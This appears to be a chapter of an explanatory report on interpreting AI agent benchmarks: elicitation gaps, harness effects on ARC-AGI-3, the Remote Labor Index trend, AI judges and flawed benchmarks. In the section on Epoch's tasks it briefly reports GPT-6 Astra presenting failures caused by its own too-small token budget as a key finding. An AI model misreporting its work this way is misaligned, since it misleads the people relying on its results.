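A paper usually contains several kinds of claim that go out of date at different speeds, so Iacono suggests deciding claim by claim what needs an update. He contrasts the statement that GPT-4o scored 68% in September 2024 with "Large language models achieve 68%". Only the second may become false as OpenAI releases new models.

Iacono sorts claims into four types, and most of them appear in the TheAgentCompany paper.

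| Type of claim | How quickly it goes out of date, according to Iacono | Example from TheAgentCompany |
|---|---|---|
| What current systems can do, and how they rank | Quickly, after a major new model or a change of harness | The best agent completes 30.3% of the tasks |
| How a system behaves in use, including its cost | Quickly, if the product or the harness changes | Gemini 2.5 Pro takes about 27 steps and $4.20 per task |
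| Patterns of error and their causes | Varies, since a pattern can outlast the score | Agents do worse on finance than on software tasks |
| Effects on people and institutions | Often more slowly | None |

The sentence most likely to be quoted from the paper is of the first type. Xu and colleagues write in their summary that harder, longer tasks are "still beyond the reach of current systems", where "current" refers to the models of early 2025 at the latest.

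It is harder to say how long the claim about finance tasks will stay valid. Xu and colleagues suspect that agents are better at programming because developers concentrate on it and because a lot of software is public, while companies keep their financial and administrative documents private. If they are right, the gap could last through several generations of models, until developers find or create enough office data to train on. The paper does not test this explanation, and the evidence for the gap includes only 12 finance tasks. Running those 12 tasks on a newer agent would be an easy first check, and Iacono recommends retesting typical failures this way.

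An error can also become rarer without disappearing. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 made about 45% fewer factual errors than GPT-4o on web-search questions. A count of GPT-4o's errors is therefore out of date, but a warning that such models make factual errors still applied to GPT-5.

Iacono presents the four types as a proposal. He has not tested whether different people would sort the same claims the same way, or whether the types predict how long claims last. The finance claim could arguably go in the first row, since it is also about what agents can do.

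The paper makes no claims about effects on people, because a language model played all the agent's colleagues. The Oxford study of health advice does make such claims, and its finding about how people asked their questions belongs in the last row. Iacono points out that even this kind of finding depends partly on the model.

In the TheAgentCompany paper, Xu and colleagues warn readers not to conclude from the benchmark alone that a job is at risk of full automation, because the benchmark does not cover all the tasks of any occupation. This limit does not depend on the model tested, so it would remain even if an agent completed all 175 tasks.

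## Check whether the test understated the model

A model can fail a task because it lacks the ability or because the test kept it from doing its best. Elicitation is testers' effort to get a model to perform as well as it can. The elicitation gap is the difference between how well a model performed on a test and how well it would have performed with better elicitation. Nobody can measure the whole gap, because nobody knows the best possible setup. Researchers estimate part of it by changing the setup while keeping the model the same, then recording how much the score changes.

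### One model in two harnesses

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness and 99.9% in another. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so an agent has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, found in tests that humans can solve all the games. The score compares how many actions an agent takes with how many human players took, so it is not the share of games finished. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

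ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and run cost at each of six reasoning settings, which control how much the model thinks before it acts. The table rounds the costs to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
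| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The harnesses differ in what information they keep for the model. The Standard harness carries forward the visible notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. When the conversation grows long, it replaces the older part with a summary, a step called compaction.

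OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the effect of these features five weeks earlier. The official harness threw away the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action. Sol could see its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many output tokens, the units of text that models produce. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize's runs of Astra show an effect in the same direction.

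A tester who ran Astra only in the Standard harness at the low setting would have reported 17.5% for a model that can nearly clear the benchmark. The Standard harness scores are still useful because ARC Prize uses them to compare models from different companies through the same minimal interface, and it thinks a future artificial general intelligence should solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter harness measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize now accepts results from both harnesses on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

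Comparing scores from different harnesses mixes the effect of the model with the effect of the harness. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 99.9%, which many news reports compared with Sol's 7.8%. But The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and admits that the site's own launch coverage also compared the two scores. With the Standard harness for both models, the score rises from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

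### What can hold a score down

The harness, tools and prompt are hard to separate because one program usually supplies all three. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues studied their combined effect using data on 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which usually runs each model on a benchmark in both a general harness and one made for that benchmark. Most of the specialised harnesses raised accuracy, though some did so only by using many more tokens. In the strongest cases, a specialised harness reached the same accuracy as the general one for about a hundredth of the cost.

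The same harness can help one model and hurt another. On GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, switching from the general harness to a specialised one raised some models' scores and lowered others'. But on a test of scientific programming, a harness that lets the agent debug its own code consistently helped models. Model rankings changed with the harness on most of the benchmarks.

Gundlach and colleagues also report that harnesses explain more of the variation in their data than models do. Their calculation holds price constant, which removes part of a stronger model's advantage because stronger models often cost more. Most of the harnesses also appear on only one benchmark, which makes it harder to separate the effect of the harness from that of the benchmark. The finding is good evidence that a score depends on both the model and the harness, but weaker evidence that the harness matters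 more.

The reasoning setting changed Astra's score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness but only about 3 in the Provider Adapter harness. When a paper doesn't report this setting, the missing detail could therefore be minor or could decide the result.

Limits on tokens, time or money can also stop an agent before it finishes. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) writes that extra budget rarely changed results until recently, because many models lost track of their work and stopped improving. Since November 2025, extra budget has made more difference for leading models on cybersecurity tasks. Working with the company Irregular, AISI found that recent models can productively use token budgets 10 to 50 times larger.

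Extra budget helps newer models more than older ones, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, and it helps most where agents can check their own work, for instance by running code. But on HealthBench, a set of medical tasks, every model stopped improving within the standard budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) suggests that the models may lack the medical knowledge, the model that grades the answers may not recognise further improvement, or the simple harness may not suit the task.

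The Decoder also reports that, across 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, the number of tokens an agent needs follows a power law in the time a human expert takes. The same token cap on every task is therefore most likely to cut off runs on the longest ones. If agents fail mostly on long tasks, a reader should check how many of those runs hit the cap before attributing the failures to task length.

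The number of attempts matters too. An agent that succeeds on 20% of attempts has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of succeeding at least once in five, if the attempts are independent. The 67% is a fair figure only if someone can easily identify a successful attempt. A programmer can do that with automatic tests, but a client choosing among five videos would have to watch them to find a usable one.

Testing a smaller, cheaper model instead of the family's flagship also lowers the score, and better elicitation cannot make up the difference because the smaller model is less capable.

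### How much better elicitation has added

In 2023, Davidson and colleagues estimated how much techniques applied after training improve a model. They measured this as compute-equivalent gain, which *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* defines as the multiplier on training compute that would produce the same improvement. According to Gundlach and colleagues' summary, some techniques were equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10 to 100. One agent harness was equivalent to multiplying it by about 10. Those estimates come from models and harnesses much simpler than today's, and the measure is hard to convert into points on a particular test.

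Experiments since then have found gains from zero to about 80 points for the same model, with the largest for Astra at the low reasoning setting. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI agents, gave 195 tasks to agents built on several versions of GPT-4. The version that OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions completed 5% in a simple harness. The June 2023 release completed 30%. METR then added better tools, a revised prompt and a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step. The score rose to 38%, though that last gain could be due to chance.

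METR's own additions therefore helped much less than OpenAI's training, which made about as much difference as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. Even if OpenAI's training counts as elicitation, the results do not support Gringras and Salahshoor, who cite this experiment as showing that elicitation matters much more than the model version.

The same experiment showed how easily a tester's choice of harness can make a model look worse. With the same model, two publicly available harnesses, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simple harness. ReAct is a basic loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again.

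METR also said its estimates could be too high or too low. It had kept some groups of tasks only if an earlier agent succeeded on at least one task in the group, which may exaggerate the differences between agents. It could fine-tune GPT-4 only in the limited way that OpenAI allows customers, and full access might have produced larger gains.

Some gaps are larger. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a 2025 forecasting study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot on SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix real bugs in software projects. A reader might have concluded that the model usually failed at this work or that it usually succeeded, depending on which score they saw.

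A developer's own tools do not always improve a model's results. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 in the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell, and neither product gave a longer time horizon than METR's default harnesses. According to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning those harnesses for two of the models it tested, and it still treats its measured horizons as lower bounds.

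Some of the gains that researchers credit to a better harness may come from spending more on tokens. In the ARC-AGI-3 runs in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), the harnesses that scored higher also used more tokens on average. The extra thinking may have raised the scores, but an agent that reaches more levels also uses more tokens to play them. For Astra, however, the run that scored 99.9% cost less than the one that scored 62.7%.

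### Why the losses do not simply multiply

Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how several modest shortfalls could combine into a large one. They start with the 80.8% that Claude Opus 4.6 scored on SWE-bench Verified and apply nine downgrades, such as a weaker harness and no tools, each of which keeps a fraction of the previous score. The fractions multiply to about 0.12, so the model would score 9.9% on a poorly elicited test. The arithmetic is correct, and even mild losses compound quickly, since nine steps that each keep 90% of the score leave 39% of it.

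The fractions are the weak part. Three of the nine come from published scores on SWE-bench Verified, and the other six are estimates based on the nearest public comparisons. Four, including all three from published scores, also involve a change of model.

| Downgrade | Fraction kept | Change of model in the same step |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.90 | Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Opus 4 |
| Cheaper tier | 0.88 | Claude Opus 4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
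| Harness | 0.53 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Tools | 0.69 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4o |

These four steps alone lower the score from 80.8% to about 23%. Part of that drop comes from moving to older or weaker models, but this calculation doesn't show how much. The harness figure may still be about right, because the score rose by the same ratio, from 33% to 62.2%, in the comparison that kept Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed.

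Multiplying also assumes that each loss stays the same when other settings change, which wasn't true for Astra. In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra without reasoning kept 98% of its max-reasoning score. The same fraction would give it about 61% in the Standard harness, but it scored 35.2%. The combined loss was larger than multiplying predicts, although the Provider Adapter scores are so close to 100% that they may hide some of the effect of reasoning.

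In other cases one setting can make up for another. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge this, and elsewhere in the paper they treat each setting as a cap on the score, so the lowest cap limits the result. Under that assumption the losses do not compound, and the same nine fractions would leave between 42% and 53% of the score. They present the 12% as an illustration from one benchmark, so it is not an estimate of how far published studies understate AI.

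### What skeptics say about under-elicitation

Ordinary users do not work to get the best performance from a model as laboratories do. An office worker types a request into whatever assistant the employer pays for, without spending weeks tuning a harness or $19,000 on a set of puzzles, and may not know that a reasoning setting exists. On this view, a score that depends on expert effort describes a system that hardly anyone uses, and a score from the plain setup better reflects what users get.

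This is right for claims about what people currently get from AI. For questions about typical use, Gundlach and colleagues also recommend testing in the harness that people will use. But a plain test setup can be worse than ordinary use. OpenAI keeps reasoning and compaction switched on in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, so its customers already have the memory that the official ARC-AGI-3 harness removed. The skeptics have a stronger case on token budgets, because few users would pay for 50 times as many tokens. Users may also write worse prompts than researchers do, which only a study with real users can measure.

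Skeptics also doubt that gains from a harness tuned to one test transfer to other work. An engineer who knows the tasks can build much of the solution into the harness, and the score then reflects the engineer's knowledge as well as the model's ability. Gundlach and colleagues give the same warning about their specialised harnesses.

In the 72 runs of *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models wrote harnesses for weaker ones, on tasks such as working out what one person believes about another's beliefs. The strong models could check their work on only 5% of the questions. Scores on that sample differed from scores on the full test by only 0.021 on average, so the strong models had not tuned the harnesses to the sampled questions. But the remaining questions came from the same benchmark, so the result does not show that the harnesses would help outside that benchmark.

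This objection applies less to the Provider Adapter harness, which uses general memory features that OpenAI also uses in its products. It applies more to Strands Agents' work. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% in the company's harness, compared with 30.16% officially. The company was testing its own product, and the claim would be much stronger if an outsider repeated the run on games the company had not seen.

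When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, Astra wrote separate maze, combat and patrol solvers for one game. That is a real ability, but the human testers had no such tools, and ARC Prize treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

The hardest objection to answer is that "it was under-elicited" can excuse any failure. A proponent can always say that the model would have succeeded with a better prompt, more time or a harness nobody has written yet. We learn nothing from that explanation if no result could count against the model.

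Skeptics are right to reject an open-ended complaint that a test understated the model, but a specific complaint can be tested. OpenAI identified two settings, changed them while keeping the model the same, and tripled the score. A specific complaint can also turn out to be wrong. Someone could have complained that METR's harnesses understated Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 because the developers' own products were better, but METR ran that comparison and the products did not do better.

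Researchers can address this by stating before the test which harnesses they will try, how long they will tune them, on which practice tasks, and how much each run may cost. A failure is then evidence that the model can't do the task at that level of effort, and anyone who still blames the setup has to name a change and test it. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, which AISI published in July 2025, is part of this effort to study elicitation through controlled experiments.

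Setting the level of effort in advance also protects against the opposite excuse, that the harness was overfitted, which could be used to dismiss any success. It cannot show that a model would fail at every level of effort, so skeptics who claim this need a different kind of evidence.

### Deciding whether the setup was adequate

The answer depends on the claim, so the same test can be adequate for one sentence and inadequate for another.

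1. Write the claim out in full. It may be about a named product, about what typical users get, or about the best that any model could do on the test date.
2. List the exact model, reasoning setting, tools, harness, prompt, budget and number of attempts. Gringras and Salahshoor offer a 13-item reporting checklist that covers these. Of 3,052 papers they could check in full, only 36 reported every setting that applied. If the settings remain unknown, a failure does not support a claim about the best a model could do.
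3. For a claim about typical use, compare the setup with what users had at the time, including the memory and tools that come switched on. For a claim about the best available AI, compare it with the strongest model on sale and the settings its developer recommended.
4. Find out where the failed runs stopped. Runs that hit the cap or got stuck on a broken tool say little about the model, which is why the Center for AI Safety set a budget for the Remote Labor Index that few projects would reach.
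5. Look for scores at more than one budget or in more than one harness. If doubling the budget changes nothing, the budget was probably large enough for that model. If the score is still rising, treat it as a lower bound. A newer model needs a new check, because older models stopped improving at budgets that newer ones can use.
6. Check whether the researchers tuned the harness on separate tasks and set a limit on the tuning beforehand. If they tuned on the test itself, the score may be too high for other work.

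Whether TheAgentCompany's test setup was adequate depends on the claim being made. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 42 of the 175 tasks (24.0%) in version 0.14.2 of OpenHands, and the setup is adequate for that claim. The result is also reasonable evidence of what a firm would have got by installing that model and harness in December 2024 without improving them. It is inadequate evidence that no AI agent of the time could do most of these tasks. A fairer test of that claim would have included o1 and a harness that worked from images of the pages, which had less trouble with the pop-up.

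## Follow the same test across newer models

The most direct way to find out whether an old failure rate still holds is to run the same tasks on a newer model. Iacono's audit found that researchers seldom do this. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety are an exception. They have been testing new agents on the 240 projects of the Remote Labor Index since October 2025. The failure rate has fallen quickly in that time, but other things besides the models also changed between scores.

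### What an agent must do to pass

According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the two organisations collected finished jobs from 358 experienced freelancers. They checked 550 projects and kept 240 that were complete, reproducible and of professional quality. The median project took its freelancer 11.5 hours and cost the client $200, but a few large jobs raise the averages to about 29 hours and $600.

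The projects come from 23 of Upwork's 64 fields of work. The organisations left out physical work, jobs such as tutoring that need contact with the client, and jobs such as search-engine optimisation whose results take a long time to judge. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) adds that reviewers had to be able to judge each result by eye or ear. As a result, the collection leans towards video, 3D models, design and sound.

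The agent gets the client's brief and files, works alone, and hands in its work once. Three reviewers compare that work with the freelancer's and decide whether it fails the brief, meets it well enough for a reasonable client to accept, or improves on the freelancer's version. The automation rate is the share of projects that reviewers place in the upper two grades by majority vote. An agent gets no credit for doing most of a job. In HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* (2026), Udari Madhushani Sehwag, a Scale AI researcher who worked on the test, gave the example of a beautiful window design with the wrong dimensions, which no client would pay for.

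The launch version of Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that reviewers agreed 94.4% of the time. But they rejected nearly everything then, and two reviewers who each accepted a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time. The figure is therefore weak evidence that reviewers agree on good or borderline work, and agents now produce much more of it.

### From 2.5% to 41.3%

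| Date of the score | Best agent | Score | Projects out of 240 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 | 1% to 5% |
| By February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 | 2% to 7% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | 12% to 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 | 35% to 48% |

The six projects that Manus, the best agent, completed were mostly small. Together they were worth $1,720 of a total of $143,991, or about 1.2%. Scale AI's launch announcement, *The Remote Labor Index*, cited the 97.5% failure rate as evidence against "the fear of imminent, widespread automation". The rate was good evidence that the agents of October 2025 could not replace freelancers, but a single measurement close to zero is poor evidence about how soon later agents could.

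The rise from six projects to ten could be due to chance. Even if Opus 4.6 completed all six of Manus's projects and four others, two equally capable agents would produce a split that one-sided about one time in eight. Scale AI's reviewers also compared the agents' work directly with one another's. These comparisons showed improvement more clearly, with newer models consistently ranking above older ones, although almost none of the work was good enough to sell.

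In June 2026, HCAMag, a news site for human resources managers, reported that the best score had "barely moved" since the launch and gave 4.17% as the latest figure. That matched the ranking, but Opus 4.6 already had that score in mid-February, and the ranking did not yet include a more capable model. Scale AI warns that human review is too slow and expensive for frequent tests of new agents. The top score on a ranking can therefore stay flat because newer models have not been tested.

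Sehwag told HCAMag that she "wouldn't expect to see a rapid jump". She also advised managers to base decisions on existing proof instead of projections. That is sensible as long as the proof is recent. In July the Center for AI Safety published the 15.8% figure, nearly four times the one in the article.

Some early reports gave Fable 5 a slightly higher score than the later figure of 15.8%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, testers had finished only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. Fable 5 passed 35 of those 218 (16.1%), and would have scored 14.6% if it had failed the other 22. The later figure fits 38 passes out of 240, so the model probably passed three of those 22.

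Fable 5 also failed in different ways from earlier agents, but a pass rate counts all failures the same. At the launch, Scale AI described an agent that had to change the cut of the diamond in a client's ring. It ignored the client's picture and delivered two new images that did not match each other. In July, the Center for AI Safety showed Fable 5's work on what appears to be the same project. Fable 5 had built a 3D model and made much better pictures of the ring, but the prongs that hold the stone were crude, and the Center judged the work unprofessional.

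In the 10 November ranking, the runners-up were far behind Fable 5.2. Welingelichte Kringen lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3%, GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%, Claude Fable 5.1 at 17.9% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 17.1%. A firm that uses any of those four should expect about half of Fable 5.2's 41% or less. The site also notes that the 41% doesn't apply to all remote work, because the test excludes client conversations and jobs that run for months.

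The November figures come from a news report of the ranking, so they should be checked against the ranking itself before anyone relies on them. There are two reasons to think the report is accurate. All five scores match whole numbers of projects out of 240 (99, 51, 50, 43 and 41), which only about a quarter of percentages with one decimal place do. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, also calls the new model's Remote Labor Index result "a large and important gain".

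Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November, one day before the ranking that includes Fable 5.2, so the testers must have had the model before it was announced.

### How much of the rise came from the models

The agents of July 2026 also had much better working conditions than those of October 2025.

| | First tests, October 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
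| Harness | OpenHands or a simulated desktop (Manus ran as its own product) | Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, with added control of mouse and keyboard |
| Time per project | One hour in the testers' own harnesses | Up to 24 hours |
| Budget per project | $30 | $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
| Software | Little relevant software installed | More than 30 professional programs |
| Checking before delivery | No separate checker | A second agent criticises the work |

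Brand and Burnham suspected in February that the first tests had understated the models' abilities. Photoshop and Fusion 360, a design program, do not run on the Linux desktop that the agents used, so the agents had to use substitutes. The OpenHands harness steered agents towards a particular video generator, and their videos had its faults, such as errors in written text.

The change that most obviously affects this test is the second agent, which the Center calls a critic. Agents tend to overrate their own work, so the critic opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the result with the brief. The first agent then revises until the critic approves the result or the budget runs out. The Center reports that this improves results but does not say by how much. In the first tests, 35.7% of failed projects were incomplete or malformed and 17.6% had technical faults such as corrupt or empty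 files. A critic that opens every file should catch many of those, but it is less likely to help with the 45.6% that were poor work. The percentages overlap because one project can fail in several ways.

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 3.75% after the Center and Scale AI had extended the time limit and installed more software, so better conditions alone did not raise the score much at first. The big gains came later, with newer models and the critic.

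In the July results, Opus 4.8 completed 20 projects and Fable 5 completed 38, both working in Claude Code with a critic. Fable 5 had three times the budget, but it also cost more per token, and the Center set both budgets so that few projects would reach the cap. The model therefore probably accounts for most of the 18-project difference.

The increase from 10 projects with Opus 4.6 to 20 with Opus 4.8 is harder to interpret because Opus 4.6 ran in a different Anthropic product, Claude Cowork. Rerunning Opus 4.6 under the July conditions would show how much of the increase came from the new setup, but the July ranking includes no such rerun of any older model.

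Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 are a closer pair, released by the same developer about ten weeks apart. They completed 43 and 99 projects. If the testers used the same setup for both, the change of model explains nearly all of the gain. Even then, Fable 5.2 could do more work within the same limits on dollars or hours, since it costs less per token and writes up to 30% faster, according to Anthropic.

Fable 5.2 improved much less on most other tests. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a command line, it scored 67.6% and Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%, according to thezvi. One of its larger gains was on BenchCAD 2.1, a test of computer-aided design, where the best Claude score rose from 49% to 75% without tools and from 65% to 83% with them. The Remote Labor Index also includes computer-aided design, which might explain some of the jump there and is a reason not to assume that Fable 5.2 is twice as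 good as Opus 5.5 at everything.

Whether the rise comes from the model or the setup matters little to a client who wants to know if the best available agent can do the job. But a researcher who attributes the whole rise to the models will overestimate how fast they are improving. Clients also care about cost, and the $150 cap for Fable 5 was three quarters of the median project's price, so a higher pass rate does not by itself make agents much cheaper than freelancers.

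### An AI judge overstated the newest models

The Center tried to replace the human reviewers with an AI judge, an agent that was supposed to open both sets of files in real programs, inspect them as a client would, and decide whether the client would accept the tested agent's work. Human reviewers had accepted 3.3% of the work of four earlier models (Manus 1.6 Max, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6). The Center adjusted the judge's threshold until it accepted about the same share, then ran it on two models that the judge had not seen.

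| | Human reviewers | AI judge | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models together | 3.3% | about 3% | none |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

The Center tuned the judge's threshold to produce the close match on the four earlier models, so that match is not evidence that the judge was accurate. On the newer models, the judge's figure rose from about 3% to 18.8%, while the human reviewers' figure rose only from 3.3% to 8.33%. Mixing the two kinds of score would also have placed GPT-5.5 (17.9% from the judge) above Fable 5 (15.8% from human reviewers).

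The judge did rank the models in nearly the right order. The correlation with the human ranking was 0.90, where 1 means the same order. The Center concludes that such a judge is useful for comparing models but not for estimating how much work they can do.

The Center attributes the error to the difficulty of judging the work. A reviewer has to open each file in the right program and know how to use it, and agents are still weak at that. For example, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model of the room was malformed and had no surface textures. Only someone who opens the 3D file can see those flaws. Older models may have fooled the judge less often because their work also looked bad at first glance.

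Human reviewers can also favor work because it looks good. Sehwag told HCAMag that reviewers sometimes preferred an agent's logo to the freelancer's, partly because models produce polished images and taste in logos is subjective. Brand and Burnham say outsiders know little about the help reviewers get in judging work as a paying customer would.

AI judges are easier to defend when they check for specific facts. APEX-Agents, a test of work in banking, consulting and law, gives the judge a list of facts to look for in the answer, and Brand and Burnham consider that reasonable. Comparing whole documents is harder. On GDPval, OpenAI's test of office tasks from 44 occupations, the automated grader agreed with experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other, according to the Center. When a new model's score jumps, a reader should check whether people or an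 AI judged it, and whether that changed since the previous score.

### Corrected tasks and familiar tasks

A score can also change because the tasks changed. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 very hard mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated because it could no longer separate the strongest models.

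Epoch AI revised the problems between the tests. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) has 43 problems, and the update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Some answers marked wrong in 2025 may therefore have been correct. But the revision cannot explain much of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% on the whole set would be only about 9% on the rest.

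Corrections matter more on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs. Digital Applied's *SWE-bench in 2026* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 as the top scorer in June 2026, at 95.0%. Developers had reported 99 of the 100 scores in that ranking themselves, and nobody had verified them. On SWE-bench Pro, a related test, one model had three different scores, and Digital Applied estimates that the harness changes scores by 10 to 20 points.

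By then, OpenAI had stopped trusting the benchmark as a measure of coding ability. In February 2026 it examined the 138 problems (27.6% of the set) that models often failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of those problems had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Epoch AI has since rated the benchmark "Flawed".

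These figures cast doubt on the 95%. At least 82 of the full set's 500 problems have flawed tests, which reject some correct answers. A model that scores 95% on the full set fails only 25 problems, so it passed at least 57 of the problems with flawed tests. Its solutions may have happened to match what the tests required, or it may have seen the original fixes in training, and the score alone doesn't show which.

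Coding agents have certainly improved since 2024, but both faults make SWE-bench Verified exaggerate the improvement. Flawed tests lowered older models' scores by rejecting some correct fixes, and exposure to the benchmark in training inflates newer models' scores.

Exposure is a smaller risk for the Remote Labor Index. Its developers published only ten projects and keep the other 230 private. Scale AI says it uses only the private 230 for the ranking, but the published scores match fractions of 240. Even if a model passed all ten public projects because it had seen them before, they would add only 4.2 points to its score. Some of the freelancers' finished work may also be online, and the testers block the websites they know about. Brand and Burnham point out that copies can survive on other sites, but they expect the overall effect to be small.

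### Partial credit and full credit

In February 2026 the Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to hand his own work to AI, and it failed all the tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that by October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on tasks from Epoch's regular work. The two results measure different things, so they don't show a rise from zero to 65% in eight months.

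Hong and colleagues expanded Ho's trial into a larger collection that includes graphic design, data analysis and research planning. They also scored it differently. The 65% is the average share of Epoch's requirements for an employee's work that the models met. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every attempt, so by an all-or-nothing standard the best models still scored zero in October.

Some of the remaining faults were serious. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it gave the models it was testing too few tokens, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. In another task, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style.

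The 65% also leaves out a success. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing a task that models can do lowers the average, so progress looks slower to readers who don't know about the removal.

Results changed little in a newer round of tests under the strict standard. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. Fable 5.2 can complete 41.3% of the freelance projects but still falls short on the work of one research organisation. Freelance jobs come with a complete brief and all the files, whereas Epoch's tasks require the agent to gather context and handle the complexity its staff deal with. Brand and Burnham had named these demands as the main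 thing missing from tests like the Remote Labor Index.

The two ways of scoring can give very different numbers for the same run. On OSWorld 2.1, which tests agents that operate a computer, Fable 5.2 scored 89% with partial credit and 55% when only complete successes counted, according to thezvi. The previous best Claude scores were 87% and 53%. Comparing the old 53% with the new 89% would suggest a gain of 36 points, when the gain was two points on either measure.

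A simple model shows how the gap arises. If a task has k requirements and the agent meets each one independently with probability q, it meets all of them with probability q^k.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | All 5 met | All 10 met |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 12% | 1% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% |

With ten requirements, raising partial credit from 0% to 65% raises full credit by only about one point, while raising it from 80% to 95% raises full credit by almost 50 points. An all-or-nothing score can therefore stay near zero while agents improve a great deal, and then rise quickly. This may partly explain the jump on the Remote Labor Index, where one serious fault can make a whole project fail. In real tasks, one misunderstanding often makes an agent fail several requirements at once, so the requirements are not independent and full credit is usually somewhat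 higher than the formula predicts.

A stricter standard can also change which model looks best. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) gives each model two scores on the same programming tasks, a basic score and a "tasteful" score that also counts design quality.

| Model | Basic | Tasteful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% |
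| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% |

GPT-5.5 had the highest basic score and the lowest tasteful score. Both scores are for July 2026, yet a reader could quote its failure rate on the same tasks as either 43% or 84%.

### Tests on which agents still fail

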